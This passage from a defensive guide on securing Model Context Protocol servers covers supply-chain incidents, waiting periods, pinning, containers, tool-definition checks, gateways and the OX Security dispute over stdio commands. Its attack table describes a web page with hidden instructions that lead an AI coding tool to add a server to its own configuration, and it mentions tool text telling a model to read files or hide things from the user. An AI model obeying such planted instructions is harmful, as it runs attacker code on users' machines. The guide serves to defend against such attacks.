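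| `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16 | 17 September 2025 | Public malware record on 26 September | 24 September | Only if npm removed it by 24 September |

Cursor launched FutureSearch's server at 10:58 on 24 March. A seven-day wait on new uploads would have limited uvx to files uploaded before 10:58 on 17 March, so it would have chosen an older `litellm`, or stopped with an error if no older version was compatible. A one-day wait would also have been enough, by any published estimate of when PyPI blocked the bad versions.

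A seven-day wait might not have been long enough to block the malicious version of `postmark-mcp`. If ThaiCERT's dates are right, the package first appeared on 15 September, so a user with that wait couldn't have installed any version before 22 September. For the next two days, npm would have offered a clean version. From 24 September it could have installed the malicious one, two days before the public malware record appeared. A fourteen-day wait would have blocked the malicious version until 1 October, after the record appeared.

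An exact pin would have helped existing `postmark-mcp` users more than a seven-day wait would have. Someone who had pinned 1.0.12 would have stayed on it until they changed the pin, but pinning wouldn't have helped someone who first installed 1.0.16 and pinned that.

The LiteLLM malware was easier to notice because it froze a developer's computer, while `postmark-mcp` seemed to work normally. mcollina reports that most malicious versions disappear within hours, but a subtle change to one server can go unnoticed for longer than users are likely to wait before installing it.

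A waiting period also depends on other people installing new releases sooner. Willison says the hope is that an attack "will be spotted by someone else". The person who caught the LiteLLM malware was one of its victims. If everyone waited a week, scanners and security companies would have to find more of the malware themselves, which is possible because they can examine a release as soon as it appears.

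### When the delayed release is a security fix

A seven-day wait also delays fixes by seven days. If `npm audit fix` finds a fixed version that is too new, npm keeps the vulnerable version, warns the user and exits with an error code. When uv can't find a suitable version, its error message doesn't show that the cutoff excluded newer ones, so a user may think the fix doesn't exist.

The delay can also break an installation that depends on a recent release. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, the maintainers of Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data processing, adopted a four-day delay. The change, *Add 4-day cooldown for uv dependency resolution* (Potiuk, 2026), also had to lower the required version of one package because its latest release was too new.

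Whether a week's delay in installing a fix matters depends on who can reach the flaw. On a local server that uses stdio, an attacker usually has to get hostile input to the server through a document, a website or the model. On a remote server, an attacker may be able to exploit the flaw directly from the internet, and attacks may begin before the week is over. The operator should install the fix for a remotely exploitable flaw as soon as they have confirmed that the advisory comes from the project's maintainers.

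Both tools allow exceptions for a single package. If the mail server's parser needs an urgent fix, Ana can add one of these lines:

```text
.npmrc            min-release-age-exclude[]=example-mail-parser
pyproject.toml    exclude-newer-package = { example-mail-parser = false }
```

The second line belongs under `[tool.uv]`. The wait still applies to the parser's own dependencies. Ana should remove the exception a week later, or every new release of the parser will skip the wait.

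A pin can delay fixes for much longer than a week, since a pinned server never updates on its own. Anyone who pins servers should subscribe to their security advisories and review the versions regularly, perhaps once a month. At each update, Ana can compare the new release with the old one using `npm diff`, as she did before the first installation. With these habits, a seven-day wait seems worthwhile for most local servers.

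### Running the server in a container

A container limits what a hostile release can reach. It runs a program with its own file system, so the program sees the user's files only if the user shares them. Model Context Protocol recommends that clients start local servers in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network, but doesn't require it. If the mail server's developer publishes a container image, Ana's configuration could look like this:

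```json
"mail": {
  "command": "docker",
  "args": [
    "run", "-i", "--rm", "--read-only",
    "--security-opt", "no-new-privileges",
    "-e", "MAIL_API_KEY",
    "example/mail-server@sha256:DIGEST"
  ],
  "env": { "MAIL_API_KEY": "..." }
}
```

The `-i` option keeps standard input open for the stdio transport. The server can't write to the image's files or gain extra privileges, and it receives the mail key but none of Ana's folders. The digest after `sha256:` is a hash that identifies the exact image. Because the image already contains the server's dependencies, using the digest is one of the simplest ways to pin the server and its dependencies together.

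If Ana builds the image herself, she should install the package during the build. Running `npm install` on her laptop first would let install scripts and build code access her files before the container existed.

A server that only reads files can have much tighter limits. mcpservers-dev's *MCP Server Security Best Practices* shows one with a read-only project folder and no network access. Ana can't turn off the mail server's network, because it needs to reach its provider, but she could allow only the provider's address. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (2025) describes a gateway with a `--block-network` option that permits only approved destinations. Docker, which sells container software, concedes that a container around the server wouldn't have prevented the mcp-remote flaw, because that proxy ran outside the container.

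In this container, the LiteLLM malware would have found no private keys, shell history or cryptocurrency wallets. It could still have read the mail key, but a network limit would have stopped the malware from sending the key to the attackers' domain. Neither measure would have stopped `postmark-mcp`, because it sent its hidden copies through the mail service it was supposed to use, which would have been an approved address.

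### Giving the server a narrow credential

A compromised mail server can do whatever its key permits inside Ana's account, even if the container works as intended. If Ana only wants help with writing, a drafts-only key is enough. A server with that key could still add a hidden recipient to a draft, but Ana would have a chance to see it before sending. If the server has to send mail, she can look for a provider that lets her restrict the sender address or the number of messages per day.

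Each server should have its own key. When Ana suspects the mail server, she can then cancel its key without interrupting anything else, and she can see in the provider's log which requests used it. The key shouldn't be in a general settings file that every local server can read.

For remote servers that use OAuth, narrow scopes similarly limit access, and the Model Context Protocol's security guide warns against requesting every scope the server advertises.

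### Comparing tools with the approved ones

When Ana approves a server, she should save its complete tool list. The `tools/list` request used to test authentication also works here, and the MCP Inspector can list a local server's tools. If she has saved the JSON reply as `tools.json`, these commands put it in a fixed order and compare it with the approved copy:

```bash
jq -S '.result.tools | sort_by(.name)' tools.json > tools-now.json
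diff tools-approved.json tools-now.json
shasum -a 256 tools-now.json
```

The first approved copy has to go through the same command in `jq`, a program for processing JSON. If the server returns the list in several pages, the comparison has to include all of them. `diff` shows what changed, and the hash is useful for automatic checks.

The fixed order prevents false alarms. Bharti once compared 781 descriptions with stored hashes without first removing the spaces that the hashing program had removed, and the comparison falsely reported 34 descriptions as changed.

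A changed definition may be harmless, since developers fix descriptions and add features. Ana should check the mail server's changes for a new tool, a new field such as `bcc`, or text that tells the model to read files or hide something from the user. She should disable the server until she has read the change. If the client lets her approve each call, she should also withdraw any standing approval for the tools that changed.

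For a remote server, she should also record the host in the configuration and the address of its sign-in page. Kraishan recommends that clients remember hosts and package hashes from first use, tell the user when either changes, and ask for consent again when a server moves to another host.

None of this detects a change in a tool's behavior that leaves its definition the same. `postmark-mcp` could add a hidden recipient without changing the description of its sending tool. Chen and colleagues try to catch such changes by storing a trusted server's responses to a set of test inputs, then later resending a random selection of those inputs and comparing the responses. In an experiment with an AI agent, this reduced the number of tasks affected by a swapped tool from 15 of 16 to 9.

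The method would have missed the hidden copies too, because the server returned its normal reply. It also suits a lookup tool better than `send_mail`, which sends a message each time somebody tests it. For mail, the provider's log of recipients would be better evidence, if it includes hidden recipients.

### Why a remote server can't be pinned

Ana chooses which files a local server runs on her machine, but her configuration for the remote mail server contains only `https://mail.example.com/mcp`, and the operator decides what runs behind that address. The operator can install new code between two of her requests, and she has no package to hash. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that a malicious operator can change tool descriptions at any time, or on a timer, without the victim doing anything.

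Some configurations make this easy to miss. In the following entry, the version number pins mcp-remote, the proxy that runs on Ana's laptop:

```json
"mail": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "mcp-remote@0.1.16", "https://mail.example.com/mcp"]
}
```

It does nothing to the mail server. A container or a waiting period on the laptop would also apply only to the proxy.

Comparing tool definitions still works, but it shows only what the server returned to that client at that moment. A dishonest operator could show an auditor the approved list and send Ana a different one. The comparison is therefore most useful inside the client, before each new list reaches the model, or in a gateway that handles all of an organisation's connections.

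Narrow permissions matter more for a remote server, because they limit access no matter what code the operator runs. If Ana's mail provider has given the operator only read access, an update to the server can't give it permission to send mail.

If the developer also publishes the server as a package, Ana or her company can run it themselves. They can then pin the code and decide when to update it, but they become responsible for installing its security fixes.

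## Setting defaults and rules for many servers

Ana can check a few servers by hand. Her employer may have hundreds of people adding servers, and most of them will never open a lock file, so the company has to make some of these decisions for its staff. The people who build clients, SDKs and server directories make other decisions for everyone through the defaults they choose.

### Finding out which servers are running

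A company can't patch a server it doesn't know about. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, includes "shadow" servers in its Top 10 for MCP. Developers or data scientists start these servers for experiments, often with default credentials and without the security team's knowledge.

NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance that the US National Security Agency published in May, recommends an inventory of all MCP agents and tools, with their versions, patch history and known security problems. The mail server's entry might look like this:

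| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Customer support tools team |
| Where it runs | Staff laptops, over stdio |
| Code | `example-mail-server` 1.4.2, with the hash of its lock file |
| Credential | One drafts-only key for each employee |
| Tools | Hash of the approved definitions |
| Next review | 5 January 2027 |

The entry should also link to a software bill of materials, a list of every component in the program. On the day of the LiteLLM attack, an inventory that listed only servers would have shown `futuresearch-mcp-legacy` but not that it contained `litellm`.

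The NSA advises companies to scan their networks regularly for servers that nobody registered. It also suggests comparing each scan with the last one, because servers can change ports. But a network scan can't find local servers that use stdio, because they don't listen on a port. To find those, companies have to search the AI applications' configuration files on their laptops.

### Letting the client enforce an approved list

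GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) describes one way to enforce the inventory. An administrator enters the address of an internal registry, which lists the servers the company allows. Employees can then find and install those servers from Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant. If the administrator also turns on the registry-only policy, Visual Studio Code blocks all other servers.

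GitHub applies this rule at runtime. A check at installation would miss an entry that somebody pasted into the configuration file by hand.

The policy covers Copilot but not every other AI application on the same laptop, so a company that allows several clients needs an equivalent control in each. The administrator should also check how each client matches servers against the approved list. To test this, the administrator can give an approved server's name to an entry that starts a different, harmless program. If the program runs, the list restricts server names but not the code that runs under them.

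Somebody also has to decide what goes on the list. Microsoft rates writing an approval policy for its Agent 365 platform as low effort, because it needs agreement between teams but no new infrastructure. Applying the policy takes more work, since each new server needs a review. If reviews take weeks, some employees will probably try to bypass them.

### Running a package mirror

An approved server can still download a malicious dependency. OWASP's *MCP04:2025*, the page of the Top 10 on supply chains, recommends internal package mirrors and a block on direct downloads from the public internet. A mirror is a company server that supplies packages in place of npm or PyPI. These settings make npm and uv use one:

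```text
In ~/.npmrc:              registry=https://packages.example.com/npm/
Environment variable:     UV_DEFAULT_INDEX=https://packages.example.com/pypi/simple/
```

The `env` block of a server's configuration can override both, so the company's firewall has to block the public registries too.

A mirror can also apply a waiting period for everyone, including staff who don't know about waiting periods. *Defense in Depth* on bernat.tech, by a maintainer of several Python packaging tools, suggests seven days, but only for organisations that can maintain the infrastructure.

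Mirrors usually keep copies of packages, so a malicious release that PyPI has removed may remain available inside the company until an administrator deletes it. OWASP also warns of dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a public package with the same name as a company's private one and a higher version number. A mirror that searches both sources and picks the highest version would then deliver the attacker's code. To prevent this, the administrator can configure the mirror never to fetch packages with the company's private names from outside.

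### A gateway or a check at each server

The mirror does nothing for remote servers, because their code runs elsewhere. For those, a company can send all MCP requests through a gateway. If Ana asks her AI application to send a message, the request would go like this:

1. Her client sends the `send_mail` call to the gateway, with a token issued for the gateway.
2. The gateway checks the token and whether Ana's team may use `send_mail`.
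3. It records who made the call and with what arguments.
4. It obtains a separate token for the mail server and forwards the call.
5. It returns the result to Ana's client.

Microsoft's *Enterprise Patterns* divides these jobs among Azure services. One routes requests, another authenticates callers, and others hold the catalogue of approved servers, record usage and block unauthorised destinations. Microsoft sells these services, but a company could build the same arrangement with other products.

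Microsoft Digital, Microsoft's internal IT organisation, combines a secure-by-default architecture with automation and an inventory. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) reports that Microsoft issues short-lived tokens with minimal permissions even for internal traffic, because a caller on the internal network may still be hostile.

| | Check at each server | Gateway |
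|---|---|---|
| Rules | Depend on each developer | The same for every server behind it |
| Logs | Spread across servers | In one place |
| An outage | Stops one server's tools | Stops every tool behind it |
| A successful attack | Exposes one server and its credentials | Can expose all of them |
| A request sent directly to the server | Still checked | Unchecked, unless the server refuses it |

Dhamsania recommends a gateway for any company with more than a handful of servers. That seems right for rules and logs, but a gateway failure can affect every server behind it. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. A second copy reduces outages but doesn't protect against an attack on a flaw that both copies share. A bug in LiteLLM, which is a gateway, made it accept made-up tokens, removing the access check for all the MCP tools behind it.

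The damage from such a bug depends on how the gateway gets its credentials. If the gateway has to exchange Ana's token with the identity provider for one that the mail server accepts, the exchange fails for an attacker with a made-up token. If the gateway uses one stored key, the mail server will accept any request the gateway forwards, including the attacker's. Each server should therefore still verify that a token was issued for that server, and the token should identify the user where possible.

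These checks can be the same across servers. Microsoft (2026) offers a package for .NET servers that adds a common set of controls through one extension method, so developers don't have to write their own.

Dhamsania also writes that Microsoft and the NSA independently favour putting a layer in front of every server to handle identity, permissions and logs. The NSA is more cautious than this suggests. It describes MCP-aware security proxies as limited and still maturing, and advises care in using them, especially with sensitive data. It does recommend an ordinary outgoing proxy that allows connections only to specific addresses.

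The NSA also wants logs to include the exact parameters of each call. For `send_mail`, those include the text of the message, so the log needs the same protection as the mailbox.

### What the NSA and OWASP recommend

The NSA criticises MCP for leaving it to developers to connect a session with an identity. It reports that many implementations have no authentication, and that those that have it often fail to separate people who may read data from people who may change or delete it. It gives the example of a weather server that somebody deploys without restrictions and later adapts to handle users' personal data.

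The NSA mentions authentication in its advice to scan for open servers and to control access to tools that handle sensitive information, but none of its nine groups of recommendations is about requiring authentication. An operator who needs to know which tokens to accept or when to return a 401 has to consult the MCP specification.

The NSA also suggests signing MCP messages and giving them an expiry time, so that an attacker can't record a request and send it again later. This would extend the protocol, so a company could require it between its own clients and servers, but an ordinary client wouldn't be able to sign messages. The guidance cites the protocol's November 2025 revision, so its warnings about stolen sessions matter mainly for servers that still use sessions.

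For supply-chain security, the NSA recommends using actively maintained projects and applying the strictest available code review to MCP servers. It also prefers local servers for private data. A local server keeps the data away from an outside operator but runs its code on the company's own machines, so this preference makes most sense together with the NSA's advice to sandbox tools and deny them access to files and networks they don't need.

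OWASP's Top 10, still in beta, ranks supply-chain attacks fourth and insufficient authentication and authorization seventh. Its supply-chain page recommends pinned versions, sandboxes, and signature checks at installation and startup. Since `npx` and `uvx` don't check provenance when they launch a server, a company would have to check it elsewhere, for example when a package enters the mirror. A startup check would need a separate launcher that verifies the installed files before running the server.

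### Who should control what stdio starts?

In April 2026 the security company OX Security started a dispute over how the official SDKs open stdio connections. An SDK takes a command and its arguments and starts that program. If the program isn't an MCP server, the connection fails, but the program has already run. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* traces a series of flaws to this behaviour.

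When Ana writes the command in her own configuration file, she is only running a program on her own computer. The command becomes dangerous when an application accepts it from somebody else. Many AI products have a web page for adding MCP servers, and a stranger who can reach that page may be able to run any program on the company's machine.

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* names 14 affected products and describes four routes to the same result:

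| How the command gets in | Products | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Through the product's MCP settings | Langflow, GPT Researcher, LiteLLM, Agent Zero, LangBot, Fay, Bisheng, Jaaz, Langchain-Chatchat | The product runs any command it receives |
| Past a list of allowed programs | Upsonic, Flowise | The list allows `npx`, which can run other commands through its arguments |
| Through a web page that an AI coding tool reads | Windsurf | Hidden instructions make the tool add a server to its own configuration |
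| In an altered network request | DocsGPT, Letta | The settings page offers only remote servers, but the product also accepts stdio |

LiteLLM fixed its flaw, CVE-2026-30623, in version 1.83.7. DocsGPT and Letta patched their hosted services, and Upsonic added a warning. Operators of these products should check the current advisories and, if there is no fix, deny strangers access to the MCP settings or turn the feature off.

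A login page may not keep strangers out. Bisheng required an account, but anyone could register. LiteLLM also required an account, but Wiz had found hundreds of LiteLLM gateways that accepted the default master key.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* estimates that the problem affects over 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The download figure is a poor measure of risk because it includes software that never accepts commands from strangers. OX's direct tests are better evidence. Its researchers ran commands on six live platforms and found 915 Langflow instances on the public internet.

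According to OX, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected, that the stdio design was a secure default, and that developers were responsible for checking the input. Model Context Protocol's security policy similarly states that a malicious local server can already run code because somebody has started it, and that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes similar replies from LangChain and FastMCP, whose libraries pass commands on in the same way.

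Anthropic has a good argument, because an SDK receives only a string of text, which doesn't show whether Ana or an attacker wrote it. Restricting the SDK to a list of common launchers wouldn't help much either. An attacker could publish a package on npm and run it with `npx` if the list includes that launcher, but leaving it out would stop many existing servers from working. The list could also block the installed server that Ana starts by its full path.

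OX's best argument for changing the SDKs is that so many developers made the same mistake. Other researchers had separately reported related flaws in products such as LibreChat and WeKnora. Flowise's developers knew about the danger and added their own filter, which OX bypassed in one step. A change in the SDKs would reach all these projects without relying on each developer to notice the problem.

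OX has proposed two versions of that change. In one, the developer defines the permitted commands and the user picks one by name. This is much stronger than a list of launchers because it also fixes the arguments. It would have blocked the attacks through settings pages and altered requests, provided outsiders couldn't edit the list. But it doesn't suit a general AI application, whose users expect to add their own servers.

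The other version is a setting that developers must turn on before the SDK will run arbitrary commands. Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told TechTalks (*Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability*, 2026) that the setting's name should state the danger clearly. Langflow's developers would probably have turned it on, since Langflow lets users add any server. The setting might have helped DocsGPT and Letta more. Their settings pages didn't offer stdio, so an error from the SDK could have stopped a connection their developers may never have meant to allow.

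This opt-in would therefore prevent only some of the flaws, but most client makers could adopt it with one line of code, and auditors could search for that line. That makes it worth adding, even if Anthropic is right about who has to check the input. Product makers would still have responsibilities of their own. A service with many users should refuse stdio entries on its own servers unless each user's programs run in a separate sandbox. OX notes that even in a sandbox, an attacker could use the computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

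Windsurf needs a different fix because its AI agent could edit the configuration file that specifies which programs to start. OX found that the other coding tools it tested require at least one user action before such an edit, but that the user may approve the edit without knowing what it does. Client makers could treat any such edit as an installation and show the full command, as SEP-1024 already requires for one-click links.

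### The test of eleven directories

OX also submitted an MCP server with a harmless test payload to 11 directories. According to TechTalks, nine of them, including LobeHub and Cursor Directory, published it without a security review. GitHub rejected it, and Cline didn't respond.

The test shows that a listing in most of these directories was little assurance that a server was safe, though it gives little indication of how many people would have installed a harmful one. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* cites GitHub's rejection as proof that directories can check servers before publishing them. Such checks may be harder for a small volunteer directory than for GitHub.

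OX wants directories to require a security manifest, a standard list of the files and network addresses that a server will use. A reader could then ask why a calendar server needs the user's private keys. But a malicious developer can write a false manifest, so the client has to block everything the manifest leaves out. Like other network limits, this blocking wouldn't have stopped `postmark-mcp`.

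### A stricter default for SDKs

Two changes to the SDKs would work well together. HTTP servers would listen only on 127.0.0.1 unless the developer chose another address, and a server on any other address would need either authentication or an explicit statement that it is public. The developer could state this with a single setting, such as a hypothetical `public=True`.

| Address | Authentication | What the SDK would do |
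|---|---|---|
| 127.0.0.1 | None | Start, and check the `Host` and `Origin` headers |
| Any other | Token check | Start |
| Any other | None, but `public=True` | Start with a warning |
| Any other | None, and no statement | Stop with an error |

Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists failures of network binding and isolation as a separate threat. But the bind address alone is a weak safeguard, because developers often change it to get a container working. Under the combined rule, developers who change the address would also have to decide about authentication.

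If the company with the exposed customer database had used an SDK with this rule, the rule would have caught the forgotten authentication. It wouldn't catch a developer who copies `public=True` from a tutorial. It would also miss a server on 127.0.0.1 if a tunnel or another program on the same machine forwards requests from the internet, because the address the SDK checks would still be local.

Some legitimate servers would stop working after an update. A server behind a gateway may leave authentication to the gateway, so the SDK would need a separate setting for that case. Developers shouldn't have to declare a private server public to start it. The maintainers could show a warning for one or two releases before turning it into an error.

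### Asking again when something changes

Client makers could also change what happens after users approve a server. The NSA notes that a server users already trust can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without anyone's consent.

With versioned tool definitions, a server would attach a version number to each definition, and the client would record which version the user approved. If `send_mail` gained a `bcc` field, the client would disable the tool until someone accepted the new version. The client would also have to compare hashes of the definitions, because a malicious server could change a definition without changing its version number.

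Requiring approval whenever a tool definition changes would be awkward for servers that offer different tools to different users or put live information in their descriptions, because their definitions could change at almost every connection. It could also stop an automated job at night, when nobody is there to approve the change. Inside a company, an administrator could review changes once for everyone. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft's Azure guidance recommends a registry that pins tool definitions and detects when they drift.

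Kraishan proposes that clients ask for consent again when a server moves to another host. The client would show the old and new addresses and wait for consent before sending any data. This would protect users whose clients follow a server's Registry entry automatically. It would rarely interrupt people, since few servers in the Registry census had moved.

Every user, or an administrator, would then have to approve a routine move to a new hosting provider, and unattended programs would stop until somebody did. The client also wouldn't prompt for approval again if an attacker bought the domain `example.com` after it lapsed, because the server's address would stay the same. The Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group has taken up the broader question of how a client can verify a server's identity before sending it a request.
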